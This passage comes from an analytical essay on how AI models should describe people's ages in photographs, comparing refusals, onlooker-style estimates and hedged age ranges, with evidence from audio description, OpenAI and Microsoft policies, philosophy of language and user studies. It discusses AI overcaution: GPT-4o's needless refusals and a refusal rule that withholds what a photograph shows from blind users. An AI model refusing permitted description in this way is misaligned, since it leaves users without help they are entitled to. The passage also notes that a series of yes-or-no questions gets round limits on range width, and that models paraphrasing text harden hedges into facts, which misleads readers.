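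Theatre describers have had the same trouble with race. One told Hutchinson and colleagues that "dark brown skin" could mean Arab, Italian, Indian or Caribbean, so describers need to say which. The describers they surveyed disagreed on whether to name a trait or describe the features that suggest it. For age, a describer can often do both, as in "a grey-haired woman in her sixties", which tells the listener how old she looks and partly why.

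### Describers know more than the model does

Professional practice is an imperfect precedent. A theatre describer has usually seen the play, read the script and watched a recording, and a second describer comments on the draft. If the actor has filled in the questionnaire, "mid-40s" may be the actor's answer rather than an impression of the actor's face. The describer also knows that the listeners want to follow the play. A model may have only one photograph and no information about why the user sent it.

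This weakens the case for copying the theatre's use of decades. It weakens the case for the museum lists much less, because a museum describing a photograph of an unknown sitter may know no more about the person's age than the model does, and calling someone a "child" or "older person" does not require a script. The user can supply the purpose. Eleven of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed used the app's "ask more" button to ask follow-up questions about a picture.

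### The people in the picture have not agreed

Actors, unlike people in the background of a holiday snapshot, have agreed to be looked at, but even they can be surprised by a description. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, a blind theatregoer at an event to meet the cast greeted an actor with something like "so you are the curvy one". The actor took no offence, but VocalEyes began asking audiences not to repeat character descriptions to the actors.

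Be My Eyes relies on its users for consent. Under the terms Be My Eyes (2023) announced that September, anyone who submits an image "of yourself or others" agrees that the company and its AI provider may process it, including in ways that some jurisdictions might count as biometric scanning. Users can agree to this for themselves, but it is hard to see how they could agree for a stranger. Redmond compares the question to guide dogs in taxis, where society decided long ago that the passenger's need outweighs the driver's objection. Society has not yet reached a similar agreement about software that analyses faces.

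The objection is serious, but it concerns the processing of the photograph and not the mention of age. By the time a model decides whether to write "a woman" or "a woman in her thirties", the company already has the picture. Leaving out her age does not take it back. Limits on what happens to the photograph protect her better. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the AI provider may use photographs only to answer the user's query, and that nobody may train AI models on them, though Be My Eyes stores them and may analyse them to improve its services. (Whether the words themselves can hurt her is a separate question.)

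### Describers disagree about when age matters

Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 71 blind or visually impaired people, 68 theatre professionals and 80 audio describers about describing traits including race, disability, body shape, gender and age. Most respondents thought that describers should mention a trait when it is relevant, but they disagreed about what counts as relevant, and one theatre professional asked who gets to decide. Theatre professionals were less likely than the other two groups to think that casting decisions made a trait worth describing. The published chart combines 16 questions, so it does not show respondents' views on age alone.

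Describers who disagree about when to mention age can still agree that they may mention it. Omitting a relevant detail is also likely to be a worse mistake than including an unneeded one. Blind theatregoers told one describer that they let details they don't need "wash over" them, but a listener who never hears a relevant detail may not know that anything is missing. This favours including age when in doubt, unless the description would become too long to follow. Age would add a great deal to a description of a birthday party, but little to one of a car with someone walking past.

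Errors are a harder problem because a blind listener often cannot check the description. Hanley and colleagues report that Facebook's researchers feared a wrong label could lead a blind user to comment inappropriately on a friend's photograph. Some of Be My AI's early testers told OpenAI that the model made basic errors with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". The participant whose daughter's age was wrong could correct the app, but she could not have done so for a stranger.

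Supporters of free description can reply that sighted people misjudge ages too, and that blind people should be able to decide for themselves whether to take that risk. This is a fair answer to a proposal to withhold age altogether. But a sighted person can usually tell when someone's age is hard to judge, and a blind person who is told only "a woman in her thirties" can't.

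## The case for hedged answers and age ranges

A describer who is unsure of a woman's age can show it by giving a wider range. A blind listener who hears "anywhere from her late twenties to her mid-forties" can tell that her age is harder to judge than if the describer had said "in her early thirties." Supporters of hedging want models to answer questions about age this way, by giving an impression, usually as a range. They accept that a photograph cannot show when someone was born, but they think a model can still say how old the person looks.

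Companies have tended to ask for either a hedged answer or an age range, but not both. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to hedge, though only about voices. Microsoft lets its customers infer an age range but not an exact age.

### OpenAI's rule for voices

GPT-4o could listen to speech and reply aloud, so users could ask it about a stranger's voice much as they had asked GPT-4V about a stranger's face. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sorts such questions into two categories.

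OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse ungrounded inferences about a speaker and to hedge when answering questions about sensitive traits. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that "could not be determined solely from audio content". OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence, eye colour and criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution is a conclusion that "could plausibly be determined solely from audio content", such as the speaker's accent or nationality. If a user asks about the speaker's accent, the model should say something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

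OpenAI says the sensitive traits carry risks, including surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. Hedging mainly protects against overconfidence and does little about either risk, because someone who wants to pick out British speakers can act on "they sound like they have a British accent" as easily as on an unhedged statement.

On OpenAI's test of both kinds of question, an early version of GPT-4o responded correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. OpenAI does not report how many of the released version's errors were guesses about traits such as intelligence, and how many were refusals of harmless questions, such as those about accents. It did report the two kinds of error separately for a related task, identifying a speaker by voice. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but answered only 83% of those it should have answered,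 such as naming the source of a famous quotation. If the questions about traits followed the same pattern, most of the errors on them were needless refusals.

### From voices to photographs

These rules and figures concern voices, and OpenAI's examples in both categories leave out age. For images, OpenAI said it had found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and it had trained GPT-4V to refuse questions about age. Applying the GPT-4o distinction to age in photographs therefore extends it beyond OpenAI's own use.

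The distinction between grounded and ungrounded traits extends naturally to photographs, because it depends on the evidence more than on the trait. Eye colour is ungrounded when the evidence is a voice, because nobody can hear it, but grounded when the evidence is a clear photograph. Apparent age is also visible in a photograph, so it is grounded there too.

Real age is a harder case because a face doesn't show exactly how old someone is. But OpenAI counted nationality among the traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, even though an accent doesn't prove nationality. Someone who grew up in Leeds, for example, may hold only a Canadian passport. A supporter of hedging can therefore argue that a face can plausibly reveal a person's rough age.

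The British accent example also understates what a hedge can do for age. An accent is a way of sounding, so "they sound like they have a British accent" claims almost the same as "they have a British accent". A woman who looks 34 may well be 41, so "looks" changes the claim much more. (Whether readers notice the change is a separate question.)

### Microsoft's exemption for age ranges

Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, which took effect in April 2025, prohibits customers from inferring "sensitive attributes (e.g., gender, race, nationality, religion, or specific age)". It does not count age range, mouth position or hair colour as sensitive attributes. The code defines neither "specific age" nor "age range".

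Microsoft's rule depends on how precise the stated age is, whereas OpenAI's rule for voices depends on how the answer is worded. "She appears to be 34" would break Microsoft's rule, though it would satisfy a rule that required only a hedge. Microsoft's rule would allow "She is in her thirties", but that answer would break the hedging rule because it states the age range as fact.

The two companies also disagree about which traits to allow. OpenAI let GPT-4o answer questions about nationality with a hedge, but Microsoft bars its customers from inferring it. Microsoft also counts gender as a sensitive attribute, so on a strict reading a customer could use a model to caption a photograph "a smiling, brown-haired person in their thirties" but not "a woman in her thirties". Microsoft probably did not mean to ban the word "woman" from captions, but lists of sensitive attributes can still conflict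 with ordinary description even when age ranges are exempt.

The exemption is older than the 2025 code. In late 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* exempted age range, hair colour and "mouth state" from its ban on inferring sensitive attributes from images or videos. A later paragraph on the same page contradicted this by prohibiting any inference of age, gender or "the presence of facial hair, hair, or makeup". This stricter paragraph closely matches the features that Microsoft retired from its face-analysis service in 2022, so it was probably a remnant of that decision. The 2025 code omits the stricter paragraph. It also drops the words "from images or videos" from the ban, which extends it to voices and text.

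Microsoft does not explain why it exempts age ranges, but it also exempts visible features such as a smile or brown hair, and it seems to treat an age range as visible too. It separately prohibits inferring emotions, so a customer may report that someone is smiling but not that they are happy. The comparison with age is imperfect, because a smile and happiness are different things, while "in her thirties" and "34" are estimates of the same thing at different levels of precision. A closer parallel would be to allow "looks about 34" and prohibit "is 34".

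### How much a range withholds

Suppose a model's best estimate of a woman's real age is 34, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. (The size of real errors is a question of measurement.) These are the chances that various answers would be correct:

| Answer | Ages covered | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| "34" | 34 | 8% |
| "34 or 35" | 34–35 | 16% |
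| "In her mid-thirties" | 34–36 | 23% |
| "In her thirties" | 30–39 | 68% |
| "Between 25 and 44" | 25–44 | 95% |

A reader who hears "in her thirties" and picks the middle of the range will guess about 35, a year from the model's estimate. Microsoft's rule therefore withholds almost no information. But it avoids the false impression that the model knows her age to the year, so it is better justified on grounds of honesty than of privacy.

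The rule also does little about a landlord who turns away older applicants, because "in her sixties" is precise enough for a filter. Microsoft covers that case with other restrictions, which apply whether the software returns an exact age or a range. It prohibits profiling that leads to discriminatory treatment and requires human oversight of decisions that could seriously affect someone's life.

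Decades are convenient ranges, but they work badly when the estimate is near the start or end of one. If the model's estimate were 39, "in her thirties" would be correct only about half the time, because the woman could almost as easily be in her forties. "Between 35 and 44" covers the same number of years and would be correct 68% of the time.

### When a range becomes a specific age

"34 or 35" is grammatically a range, but it suggests that the model can estimate someone's age to within about a year. Microsoft doesn't define its terms, so a customer cannot tell from the code whether it allows either that answer or "mid-thirties".

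A sensible test would compare the range with the model's usual error. If the model is typically wrong by about five years, a two-year range is too precise and should count as a specific age. This test would allow narrower ranges for more accurate models, and for babies than for adults with any model. But customers would have to measure a model's errors before they knew which answers were allowed. A fixed minimum, such as five years, would be easier to enforce, but it would be far too wide for a baby and too narrow for many adults.

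A determined user could also get around any minimum width by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is she over 35?" Each answer on its own leaves a wide range, but it can halve the remaining possibilities, so five questions are enough to reduce 32 possible ages to one. The result would be no more accurate than the model's original estimate of 34, although the user might well trust it more because it seems to have been checked several times.

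### OpenAI's current guidance

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main public guidance on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025) has no rule on describing the age of someone in a photograph. Its privacy section prohibits answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, but the examples involve details such as phone numbers and home addresses.

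OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since then, and its change summaries mention no such rule. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which concern teenagers who talk to ChatGPT, not teenagers in pictures. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and made some smaller changes. OpenAI may still have an unpublished rule about age, since it says the public Model Spec may not include every detail.

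Some general rules in the October 2025 version favour ranges. When a model is uncertain about a number, OpenAI wants it to use approximate terms and round figures, or a range where appropriate. In one example, the question is how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not. Giving a stranger's age as "34" from one photograph is a similar mistake.

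OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged answer about age is therefore better than a refusal if it is right and worse if it is wrong. A model can choose between hedging and refusing based on how likely its answer is to be right.

OpenAI gives only the order, but putting values on the outcomes shows what the choice depends on. Let a hedged right answer be worth *a*, let a hedged wrong answer cost *b*, and count no answer as zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, a hedged answer is better than silence when

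p × a > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > b / (a + b)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%. "In her thirties", at 68% in the table, passes the first threshold but not the second. "Between 25 and 44" passes both. But a wider range is less useful, so *a* falls as *p* rises, and a range like "between 0 and 110" is almost certain to be right but has almost no value.

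There is a good argument for using a hedge with an age range. Adding "looks" generally makes the answer more likely to be true without widening the range, because the answer no longer depends on the person's real age. The gain is smaller for a user who needs the real age and will treat the answer as an estimate of it.

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also preferred that models that cannot answer in full briefly explain why and then help as far as they can. If asked a stranger's real age, a model might say, "A photograph can't show her exact age, but she looks to be in her thirties." OpenAI designed this approach for requests that its rules restrict, and it does not list age estimates among them, but the format suits questions about age well.

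Sometimes the best answer doesn't mention age. OpenAI wants models to omit uncertain, nonessential details and to avoid unprompted personal remarks about the user. If someone sends a selfie and asks whether a jacket fits, the model has no reason to mention how old they look.

### One family photograph under three rules

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a toddler, a woman and an old man on a sofa. The toddler is a boy, so "she" can only mean the woman. A model might answer three questions as follows:

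| Question | Refusal rule | Onlooker rule | Hedge-and-range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this" | "Three people are on a sofa. One is much smaller than the others." | "A woman in her thirties has a toddler on her lap. An old man is sitting next to them." | "A toddler is on the lap of a woman who looks to be in her thirties. The man next to them looks to be in his seventies." |
| "How old does she look?" | "I can't comment on people's ages." | "About 34." | "She looks to be in her thirties." |
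| "How old is she?" | "I can't tell her age from a photograph." | "About 34." | "A photograph can't show her exact age, but she looks to be in her thirties." |

The refusal rule works worst for "Describe this", because a blind user would not learn that the picture shows a toddler and might not think to ask. It also fails for "How old does she look?", because the model withholds something the photograph shows. It works much better for "How old is she?", because the model's answer is true and includes a reason, though a user who would have been happy with an estimate gets nothing.

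The onlooker rule works well until the user asks "How old is she?" The model then gives the same answer as before, although the question is now about her actual age, and the user may not realise that "about 34" still describes how old she looks. A sighted friend might answer the same way, but a blind user may have no information other than the model's answer.

The onlooker rule isn't obviously limited to age, so a model asked to "describe this" could also report the family relationships an onlooker would assume. Many sighted people would call the group a grandfather with his daughter and grandson, though the old man could be the boy's father. Hedging the ages doesn't prevent this mistake, because the model could still add "with her father" to a carefully worded description of the woman.

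Hedging and giving an age range works best for the question "How old is she?", where it separates what the photograph shows from what it cannot. It can be too cautious for "How old does she look?" If nearly everyone would guess between 33 and 35, "about 34" is more useful than "in her thirties". The range should reflect how much observers disagree about how old she looks, which may be much less than the uncertainty about her real age.

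When a user asks a model to "Describe this", the main drawback of the hedge-and-range rule is that it makes the description longer. Two hedges are easy to listen to, but a photograph of a wedding party could need twelve. The model could hedge once for the whole group, with "their ages are guesses from how they look", or give ages only for the people who matter to the picture. It should not hedge about a toddler, because "a child who appears to be a toddler" suggests a doubt that nobody looking at the picture would have.

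### Hedges that make an answer useless

If developers penalise wrong answers heavily during training and vague ones hardly at all, they may get a model that answers "How old does she look?" like this:

"The person looks like they may be between young adulthood and middle age, although appearances can be misleading and I cannot verify anyone's age."

This answer is almost impossible to prove wrong, but the user learns from it only that the woman is an adult. "Appear" is useful because it shows that the answer is about her looks. The opening phrase and the final warning repeat this. "May possibly" adds doubt about how old she looks, which would make sense if her face were blurred or turned away, but not if the photograph is clear. The range is so wide that it rules out only the toddler and the old man in the family photograph.

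In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers, partly because users may find them condescending. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of its ChatGPT models, had reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI was describing answers in general, but a model can make all three mistakes about age by refusing to discuss it, adding too many warnings or stating an estimate such as "34" as fact.

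Hedging every judgement equally, even when there is no doubt, also hides which ones are uncertain. If a model says "appears to be" about the toddler, the woman and the old man alike, a blind listener cannot tell that the judgement about the toddler is almost certain and the other two are rough.

Normally, one word such as "looks" and one age range are enough. When the picture makes age harder to judge, the model should say how, as in "Her face is in shadow, so I can only say that she looks like an adult." OpenAI gives a similar example in the Model Spec, where a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The preferred reply explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. OpenAI marks both a bare refusal and a confident guess as violations.

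Some users will insist on a single number, as VLAgeBench did in its tests. OpenAI's Model Spec classes its rules about expressing uncertainty as guidelines, the lowest level of authority, which users can override. A model that follows the Model Spec would probably give the number. If a company didn't let users override the rule to hedge and give a range, the model would have to refuse the request or ignore the requested format. "About 34, going by her looks" is a reasonable compromise in a chatbot, but a Microsoft customer who built an app to give that answer would probably break Microsoft's ban on inferring a specific age.

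## Whether "looks forty" claims less than "is forty"

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at 52, but most people who see it guess she is about forty. If a model outputs "She is forty," it is wrong by twelve years. Whether "She looks forty" is also wrong depends on what "looks" means, and philosophers distinguish uses of the word that lead to opposite answers.

### Comparing her and guessing her age

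In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished three uses of verbs such as "look", "seem" and "appear". Two of them, the comparative and the epistemic, matter for age. Brogaard's *The Phenomenal Use of ‘Look’* (2014) includes everyday examples of both. "A princess should always look like a lady" is comparative, because it likens a princess's appearance to that of a certain kind of person. "It looks as if Biden won't win in Delaware" is epistemic, because it gives a conclusion the speaker has drawn from evidence, which need not be visual.

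In the comparative use, "She looks forty" means that she looks the way forty-year-olds usually look, which can be true of a woman who is 52. In the epistemic use, it means "From her looks, I take her to be forty." This is a guess about her real age, and for the same woman it is wrong by twelve years. A speaker who learns that she is 52 can no longer sincerely make that guess but can still make the comparison, usually by stressing the verb: "Well, she *looks* forty."

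Frank Jackson's 1977 version of the distinction kept these two uses. As Tye explains, Chisholm and Jackson differed over the third, which Jackson called phenomenal. It describes an appearance directly, without comparing it to anything, as in "The tomato looks red." Jackson limited it to colour, shape and distance, which leaves out age. Philosophers still dispute whether "looks" has several senses or only one.

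The comparative use of "looks forty" is close to apparent age but not identical to it. If people usually underestimate the age of forty-year-olds, a typical forty-year-old might have an apparent age of 37 but still look the way forty-year-olds usually look.

In the comparative use, "looks forty" makes a different claim from "is forty", not a weaker one, and either can be true without the other. The epistemic use is the only one in which "She looks forty" is a more cautious way of saying that she is forty.

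*Experimental Ordinary Language Philosophy* (Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2019) quotes an example from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin that helps show how a model is likely to be using "looks forty". Someone who says that petrol looks like water is only describing petrol, because they know what it is. Someone who says "This looks like water" about an unknown liquid may be giving a reason for thinking that it is water. A daughter who says "My mother looks forty" knows her mother's age and is describing her looks. A model describing a stranger is like the person with the unknown liquid, so a listener will naturally take its answer as a guess about real age, unless the question was only about looks.

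The wording can favour either a guess or a comparison. "It looks as if she is forty" and "She appears to be forty" are most naturally read as guesses. "She could pass for forty" is almost purely a comparison, and it suggests that she is some other age.

### Blurring the number or weakening the commitment

In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) sorted the hedges doctors used in a paediatric intensive-care unit into two kinds. Approximators, such as "about" in "She is about forty", make the content of a claim less precise. Shields, such as "I think" in "I think she is forty", weaken the speaker's commitment to the claim.

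Approximators and shields each have two subtypes, which Gribanova and Gaidukova apply to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*. Approximators include rounders, such as "about", and adaptors, such as "sort of". A plausibility shield, such as "I think", marks the claim as the speaker's own opinion, while an attribution shield, such as "according to the caption", makes someone else responsible for it.

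Here is how typical descriptions of the 52-year-old woman fare:

| Description | Kind of wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "She is about forty." | Approximator | False |
| "She is in her forties." | Age range without a hedge | False |
| "I think she is forty." | Plausibility shield | A wrong guess |
| "According to the caption, she is forty." | Attribution shield | An accurate report, if the caption gives that age |
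| "She appears to be about forty." | Approximator and shield | A wrong guess |
| "She looks forty" (a guess from her looks) | Plausibility shield | A wrong guess |
| "She looks forty" (a comparison) | Neither | True |

An approximator, such as "about", makes a claim easier to satisfy. "About forty" is true of a woman of 41, and most people would accept it for one of 42. A shield, such as "I think", signals uncertainty but leaves the claim itself unchanged. If she is 41, "I think she is forty" is still wrong, although nobody would blame the speaker for being a year out. A model whose estimates are typically several years out therefore needs an approximator or an age range, because "I think" signals that the estimate may be wrong but not by how much.

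The comparison in the last row is about her looks, so it isn't a hedge in the linguists' sense. It can itself be hedged. "She looks about forty" makes the comparison less precise, and "I think she looks forty" would make sense if her face were partly in shadow.

### Why listeners conclude that she is about forty

Even when a model describes only her looks, a listener will usually come away with a belief about her age. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice, 1961), the philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference using the sentence "It looks red to me." A person who says this normally implies that somebody doubts or denies that the thing is red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Austin held that such sentences are only correct when there is some reason for doubt or denial. Grice replied that the implication comes from a general principle of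 conversation rather than from the meaning of "looks". The principle is that people should not make a weaker statement when they could make a stronger one, unless they have a good reason.

His simplest example is a man who says that his wife is either in the kitchen or in the bedroom. Listeners conclude that he doesn't know which, because if he knew, he would normally name the room. The word "or" does not itself mean that he doesn't know.

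Now suppose a user asks how old the woman in the photograph is, and the model replies, "She looks forty." The user can reason as follows:

1. The model did not say that she *is* forty, so it probably doesn't know.
2. If it knew that she was some other age, such as 52, it would have given that age, because that was the question.
3. It mentioned her looks because they are the best evidence it has.
4. People who look forty are usually somewhere near forty, so she probably is too.

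"Looks forty" is less informative than "is forty" for someone who wants to know her age, and that is enough for the reasoning to work. It is not strictly weaker, since neither claim follows from the other. The third step also assumes that speakers try to be relevant, a principle Grice added in later work.

The implication changes if the listener thinks the speaker knows the real age. A nephew presumably knows how old his aunt is, so when he says "My aunt looks forty", he suggests that she is *not* forty, rather than that he is unsure.

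Grice's test for this kind of implication is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. A speaker can say "She looks forty, but she is 52," but "She is forty, but she is 52" is a contradiction. Context can also cancel the implication. Grice's example is a patient telling an oculist how things look. A casting director who asks which of three actors looks forty creates a similar context, because the director wants to know what an audience will see, not the actors' actual ages.

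A model can seldom fully cancel the implication that the woman is about forty. If it says "She looks forty, but a photograph can't show her exact age", the user learns that the estimate may be wrong, but forty is still the best estimate available. To remove that estimate, the model would need evidence of her real age, such as a caption or a birthday banner in the picture. If it had a caption giving her age as 52 and still said only "She looks forty", its answer could be true but seriously misleading, a combination Grice allowed for.

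### An experiment on "looks" and "is"

Fischer and colleagues tested whether readers make such inferences even when the text contradicts them. They gave students pairs of very short stories that differed in one verb and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, a hill either "seemed" or "was" quite steep, and in both versions a rambler thought it was gentle. If "seemed" only describes an appearance, the rambler's opinion conflicts with neither version, and students should choose each about half the time.

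When sentences described visible things such as hills and shoes, 73 English speakers preferred the "was" version to the "looked" version 68% of the time on average. With the closest verbs in their own languages, 48 German speakers did so 73% of the time and 89 Japanese speakers 57%. Readers of the "looked" version apparently inferred that whoever saw the hill thought it was steep, so they found the rambler's contrary opinion odd. For things that nobody can see, such as a plan that "looked" good, English speakers chose the "was" version only 49% of the time.

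A follow-up study, *Inappropriate stereotypical inferences*, showed that questionnaires like this cannot exclude other explanations. It also measured reading times, and the results again supported the inference. The published examples are not about age, but the same habit would lead readers of "She looks forty" to assume that the describer thinks she is forty.

One German result is relevant to the choice between "seems forty" and "seems to be forty". For visible things, readers preferred "was" to the equivalent of "seems to be" 75% of the time, and to the equivalent of plain "seems" 66% of the time. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, "to be" makes a description sound a little more like a guess about the facts.

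### How much readers discount a hedged answer

Experiments on language models have mostly tested shields such as "I'm not sure". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. One group had no AI system. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and could also look things up. Half of the AI answers were correct. For two of these groups, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

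| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points over the 58.4% found among people who never saw the AI's answers. First-person hedges removed about a quarter of that increase. The effect of impersonal hedges was too small to distinguish from chance when groups were compared, but people shown impersonal hedges agreed with hedged answers less often than with unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%).

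The improvement in accuracy is more impressive, but it might not carry over to photographs. The hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong, so they could not have pointed people to the errors. They seem to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the questions with hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Someone who wants to know a stranger's age from a snapshot usually has nothing to search for, so a hedge could make them less sure of the estimate without helping them find a better one.

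Readers notice how strong a hedge is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were to be correct. Participants were more confident in answers worded with "I am somewhat sure" than with "I am not sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding three sentences on grey hair, wrinkles and posture may therefore make a model's estimate of "about sixty" more persuasive without making it more accurate.

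When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scores were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues selected only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the finding is mainly about readers. It adds to the case against a laboratory rule requiring the same hedge before every age.

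Some hedges barely reduce how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer given its opening words. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "It's most likely", the same as for "I am sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 4% and 84% is too large to dismiss. "She's most likely forty" may be cautious by a statistician's standards, but many readers will act on it as if it were certain.

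### What "looks" adds that "I'm not sure" does not

These experiments tested admissions of doubt, and none used ages or photographs. Unlike an admission of doubt, "looks" gives the basis of the estimate. A listener who hears "I'm not sure, but she's forty" doesn't know whether the model is trying to remember a biography, reading a blurred caption or judging a face. "She looks forty" indicates that the evidence is her appearance, so the listener knows that a birth certificate or her sister's word would be better evidence.

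Saying "looks forty" also makes correction easier. If the user replies that the woman is 52, a model that said "She is forty" has to withdraw its statement. A model that said "She looks forty" can accept the correction and keep its description, so the user learns how old she looks as well as knowing her age. Some people would complain that this lets the model avoid ever being wrong. The complaint is fair if the model was asked her real age and switches to describing her looks only when corrected. It isn't fair if the model described her looks from the start, because other observers' guesses can still prove that description wrong.

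### When someone passes the description on

These advantages are lost if the wording changes, as it may when an editor shortens a caption or a user asks another model to rewrite a description or summarise a folder of them.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how language models change hedges when they rewrite text. They had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original, and its judgements matched the human average better than a typical reader's did. Rewriting changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 75% of cases for the scientific sentences, depending on the model and the task.

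The radiology reports are more like photograph descriptions, because they record what an image suggests about one person. The rates there were lower, from 12.5% to 38.3%, and four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one example, a model turned a possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray into a definite one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

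In scientific paraphrases, the share of sentences with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1% with instructions to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so they roughly balanced out on average, but an individual description could still change from "looks forty" to "is forty".

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection in Japanese YouTube* (2026) found that summarising video transcripts removed mainly conversational hedges, while formal ones were more likely to survive. If the same is true of English descriptions of photographs, "I'd guess she's forty or so" is more likely to lose its hedge when summarised than "estimated age: 40".

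Many AI assistants also store shortened notes about earlier conversations. In a test in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two memory products rewrote every hedged remark as fact, while a system that stored the original words rewrote none.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) then tested which wording best preserves a claim's uncertainty when a model shortens the text. Two Claude models had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words, a much harsher limit than in ordinary editing. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its uncertainty in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", and once with it in a labelled field. The uncertainty survived 14.4% of the time as an aside and 30.3% as a labelled field with Haiku 4.5, and 40.8% and 56.1% with Sonnet 4.5. Adding words to the aside did not help. Labels clearly worked better, but Haiku still lost the labelled uncertainty more than two-thirds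 of the time, often because it dropped the whole claim.

A qualification may also be easier to lose when only grammar expresses it. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested whether stored notes preserve signs that a fact is temporary. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept phrases such as "for now" more often than a verb form with the same function. In "looks forty," only the verb expresses the qualification, and a model that shortens "a woman who looks forty" to "woman, 40" may not detect that the meaning has changed.

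If a database field called "age" accepts only whole numbers, "She looks about forty" is stored as 40, and anyone who reads the record later will assume that it is her real age. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often this happens to ages estimated from photographs. VLAgeBench's instruction to give "a numeric value only" removes the hedge before the answer reaches a database.

A better record would have fields for apparent age ("35–45"), the source ("model's estimate from one photograph") and the date of the picture. The field for real age should stay empty until someone has evidence of the person's age. Labelling guesses as guesses is also in line with data protection advice, and any program that copies the estimate needs to copy its label too.

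## How closely apparent age follows real age

An apparent age of "35–45" in such a record is also evidence of the person's real age. Clapés and colleagues compared the mean guess for each face in the APPA-REAL database with the person's real age and found an average absolute difference of 5.98 years.

A model that perfectly predicted how old everyone in the APPA-REAL dataset looks would still miss their real ages by six years on average. The gap is much larger for a few faces. Observers judged one 75-year-old man to be 55 and a 55-year-old person to be 71.

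Barthold Jones and colleagues found that the gaps between mean guess and real age on the AgeGuess website follow a bell curve centred close to zero. They had deleted the guesses furthest from each photograph's mean, and their players saw the real age after every guess, so untrained observers would probably produce a less tidy curve. The average gap can also be near zero because errors cancel out, for example when guesses are too high for the young and too low for the old.

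### Who looks older or younger than they are

In the APPA-REAL dataset, observers overestimated the ages of people between 10 and 30 and underestimated the ages of those over 30. In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (2026), Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues report that guesses are usually about four years too high for young adults and five years too low for old ones. They report the same pattern across several sets of faces, and in software as well as people. The likely cause is that unsure observers shift their guesses towards a typical age, somewhere in the forties.

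Clapés and colleagues also labelled the APPA-REAL faces by gender, ethnicity, makeup, expression and the age of the photograph. Observers overestimated the ages of girls and women up to about 20 and underestimated the ages of older women. For men, the shift from overestimation to underestimation came at about 35. Girls of 13 to 18 looked about five years older than they were. Below age 77, the gap between apparent and real age was larger for women than for men.

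Makeup may explain part of this difference, since 1,644 of the 1,661 faces with obvious makeup were women's. Makeup made people over about 27 look younger, probably by hiding wrinkles, but made people under 24 look older, perhaps because observers associate makeup with adults. Clapés and colleagues attribute the mean guess of 27.69 for the 19-year-old to makeup. The bias was much smaller for faces without makeup.

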